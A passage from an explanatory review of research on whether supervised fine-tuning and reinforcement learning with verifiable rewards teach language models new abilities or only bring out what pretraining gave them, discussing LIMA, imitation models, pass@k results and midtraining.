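| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

A pretrained model fine-tuned only on poems could write a reasonable biography or recipe on request. The three rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. They contained no information about how to answer any particular request.

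Another test helps explain these results. The researchers checked whether each model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to that request's answer than to the answer to a different request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. The base model could evidently already match answers to requests, but it gave all such answers too little probability to write them.

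Instruction data in pretraining could have produced the same pattern, so the team repeated the main experiment with an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on answers alone raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning brings out the habit of following requests, but it provides much less evidence about skills such as difficult mathematics.

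### Style without knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied what a model gains by imitating a stronger one. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had shared. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models fell well short of ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

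| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models copied its style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. Nearly all the imitation models' answers sounded authoritative, whether or not they were right.

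This weakens part of the case for LIMA, which also relied on crowd workers' preferences, because workers who don't check the facts may reward a good imitation of an expert. But the result supports the hypothesis itself, because the models learned a style easily and gained no knowledge from it. The improvement in the last row probably came mostly from practice at giving short factual answers, since 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of the material on the test.

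Kaplan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models thousands of facts the models did not already know, so a strict version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tuning never adds knowledge, is false.

### Reasoning scores that keep rising

If a few examples bring out everything a model can do, scores should level off early. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models, with up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

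$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The formula can describe only part of the curve, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

To separate style from reasoning, the team had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in wrong answers. Formatting mistakes stopped declining after about 100 examples, much as LIMA's developers would expect. Reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the full size of each training set, which was 7,500 examples for mathematics.

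The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the math version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it picked the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24%. Judged by win rates alone, general chat examples would have seemed the better training for mathematics.

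These results rule out the idea that a small set of chat examples brings out all of a model's abilities, but they don't show that the additional training taught the model to reason. The training may have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, for example by raising its success rate on a problem from one in twenty attempts to one in two. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test how many problems the base model could solve with repeated attempts.

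Another of their experiments has the same difficulty. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training. For one question, the model had to name the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. With a description of the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and a version trained to answer older questions in several steps answered 71%. Part of this gain probably came from learning how to respond rather than from better reasoning, because the base model also failed about half of the direct questions, whose answers were in the prompt. Without the description, the trained version answered 32% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 8% for the base model. Its extra training contained no newer facts, so it must have made better use of what it already knew, or guessed better.

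### What a small dataset can prove

The size of a dataset limits how much training can add. LIMA can write about far more history and cooking than its 1,000 fine-tuning answers could contain, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining. But a small dataset can still teach something new, just as a card player can learn a game they couldn't play before from a page of rules. And a skill that takes thousands of examples to improve may have been present from the start but unreliable.

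*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes much of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It measures how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task with the model's help, rather than counting examples. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance when they used the post-trained models. By this measure, post-training can be very useful even if it leaves the best achievable performance unchanged, because it makes that performance much easier to reach.

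### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The same dispute arose over RLVR, and researchers have mostly tried to settle it with pass@k. Suppose a test has five easier and five harder problems, and training changes the chance of solving each one as follows.

| | Each easier problem, per attempt | Each harder problem, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 3% | 17% | 98% |
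| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 55% |

The model is now more than twice as likely to succeed on the first attempt. But with 100 attempts, it solves each harder problem only 10% of the time, down from 95%. Training can have this effect because it reinforces only answers that the model samples. If the model samples eight answers per prompt, at least one is correct just 22% of the time on a harder problem. Otherwise, the eight answers provide no signal, while updates from the easier problems keep changing the model.

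The table also shows why pass@100 can understate a model's abilities. With 5,000 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly solve each harder problem too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult math problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others.

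| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. In a comparison of six algorithms, three still matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, so RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

The team also tested published models for mathematics and code, and a model it had trained to answer math questions about images. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but their starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions that it could already produce. Less varied output, which Karouzos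 and colleagues measured in Olmo 3, explains only part of the loss. When Yue's team sampled the trained models more randomly to match the base model's variety, the trained models improved slightly but still fell behind.

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning on a strong teacher's answers was very effective at adding reasoning to smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale reinforcement learning.

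This is the best evidence that supervised fine-tuning can teach new abilities, because the base model did not catch up even with more attempts. However, Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* gives a more extreme example, in which the base model reached a perfect score on a set of probability problems with 8,192 attempts. The problems had only 30 possible answers, so the score is no evidence that the model could solve them.

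Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six hardest remaining problems they could judge. In programming, where guessing almost never passes all the tests, the curves crossed as they had in mathematics.

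Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct. On this measure, the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model stayed ahead of its Qwen2.5 base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model on AIME 2024, counting only the final answer, and found that the base model overtook it given enough attempts.

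Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of answers with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With many answers per prompt, the average GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct reasoning}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{faulty reasoning}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

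where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favors correct reasoning even though it never checks the reasoning directly.

However, this doesn't settle whether the reasoning is new. If $p$ is zero, the model has no correct reasoning to reinforce, so the argument fits Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR amplifies abilities the model already has. The measurements are harder to reconcile. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge, which they checked by hand, but a judge that accepts only complete reasoning may reject a base model's valid solutions because they skip steps. Lucky guesses clearly inflate pass@k in mathematics, but they can't explain the results in programming.

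### Longer training and other tasks

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new reasoning patterns after training. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggested that earlier runs may have been too short and too narrow for real exploration, but it also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues trained for longer on only one kind of problem, pass@k fell further. Longer training probably helps only with suitable data and settings, if it helps at all.

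Whether training expands what a model can solve also depends on the type of task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained on several kinds of tasks. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version, but the larger one never did. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code, training expanded what both models could solve. The paper notes that pass@k depends on the sampling settings, which may be why its 32-billion-parameter result differs from Yue and colleagues' result for DAPO.

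*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports both losses and gains in the same model. It compares which problems a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model could solve within 256 attempts before and after GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model lost 6.3% of the problems and gained 5.4%. The small net loss is weak evidence of an overall decline, because three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and a rarely solved problem can be counted as lost or gained by chance. But comparing only total scores would have hidden most of the changes in which problems the model solved.

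*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves, like the harder ones in the worked example. It proposes reinforcing correct answers only where the base model already succeeds often enough, and keeping the model close to its original probabilities on the riskier problems. In a study of 3,000 prompts, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

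The clearest recent gain comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning (RL), the model solved more problems than its SFT starting point at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The RL model also solved more problems with eight attempts than the SFT model did with 256.

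The SFT model was still catching up, though, as the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. The SFT model may solve some of the remaining problems very rarely. But a solution that takes thousands of attempts is of little use to most people, so for them this training did add an ability.

### Skills that midtraining supplied

A base model that can already solve a problem may have learned how from instruction data rather than ordinary web text. Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data, and Qwen2.5's probably was too. If reinforcement learning adds no new skills to such a model, the instruction data may have already taught them. This may also be why GPT-4's exam scores were unchanged after RLHF, but OpenAI did not publish what its base model was trained on, so readers can't check.

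*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that RLVR has worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. This fits the idea that midtraining prepares a model for RLVR. But differences in training data can't explain the whole pass@k dispute, because Yue and colleagues also saw a Llama 3.1 base model overtake its trained version.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests this more directly by controlling everything the model has seen, using artificial reasoning problems built from known basic operations. Models could carry their reasoning over to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little exposure to those contexts. With the same total computation, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.
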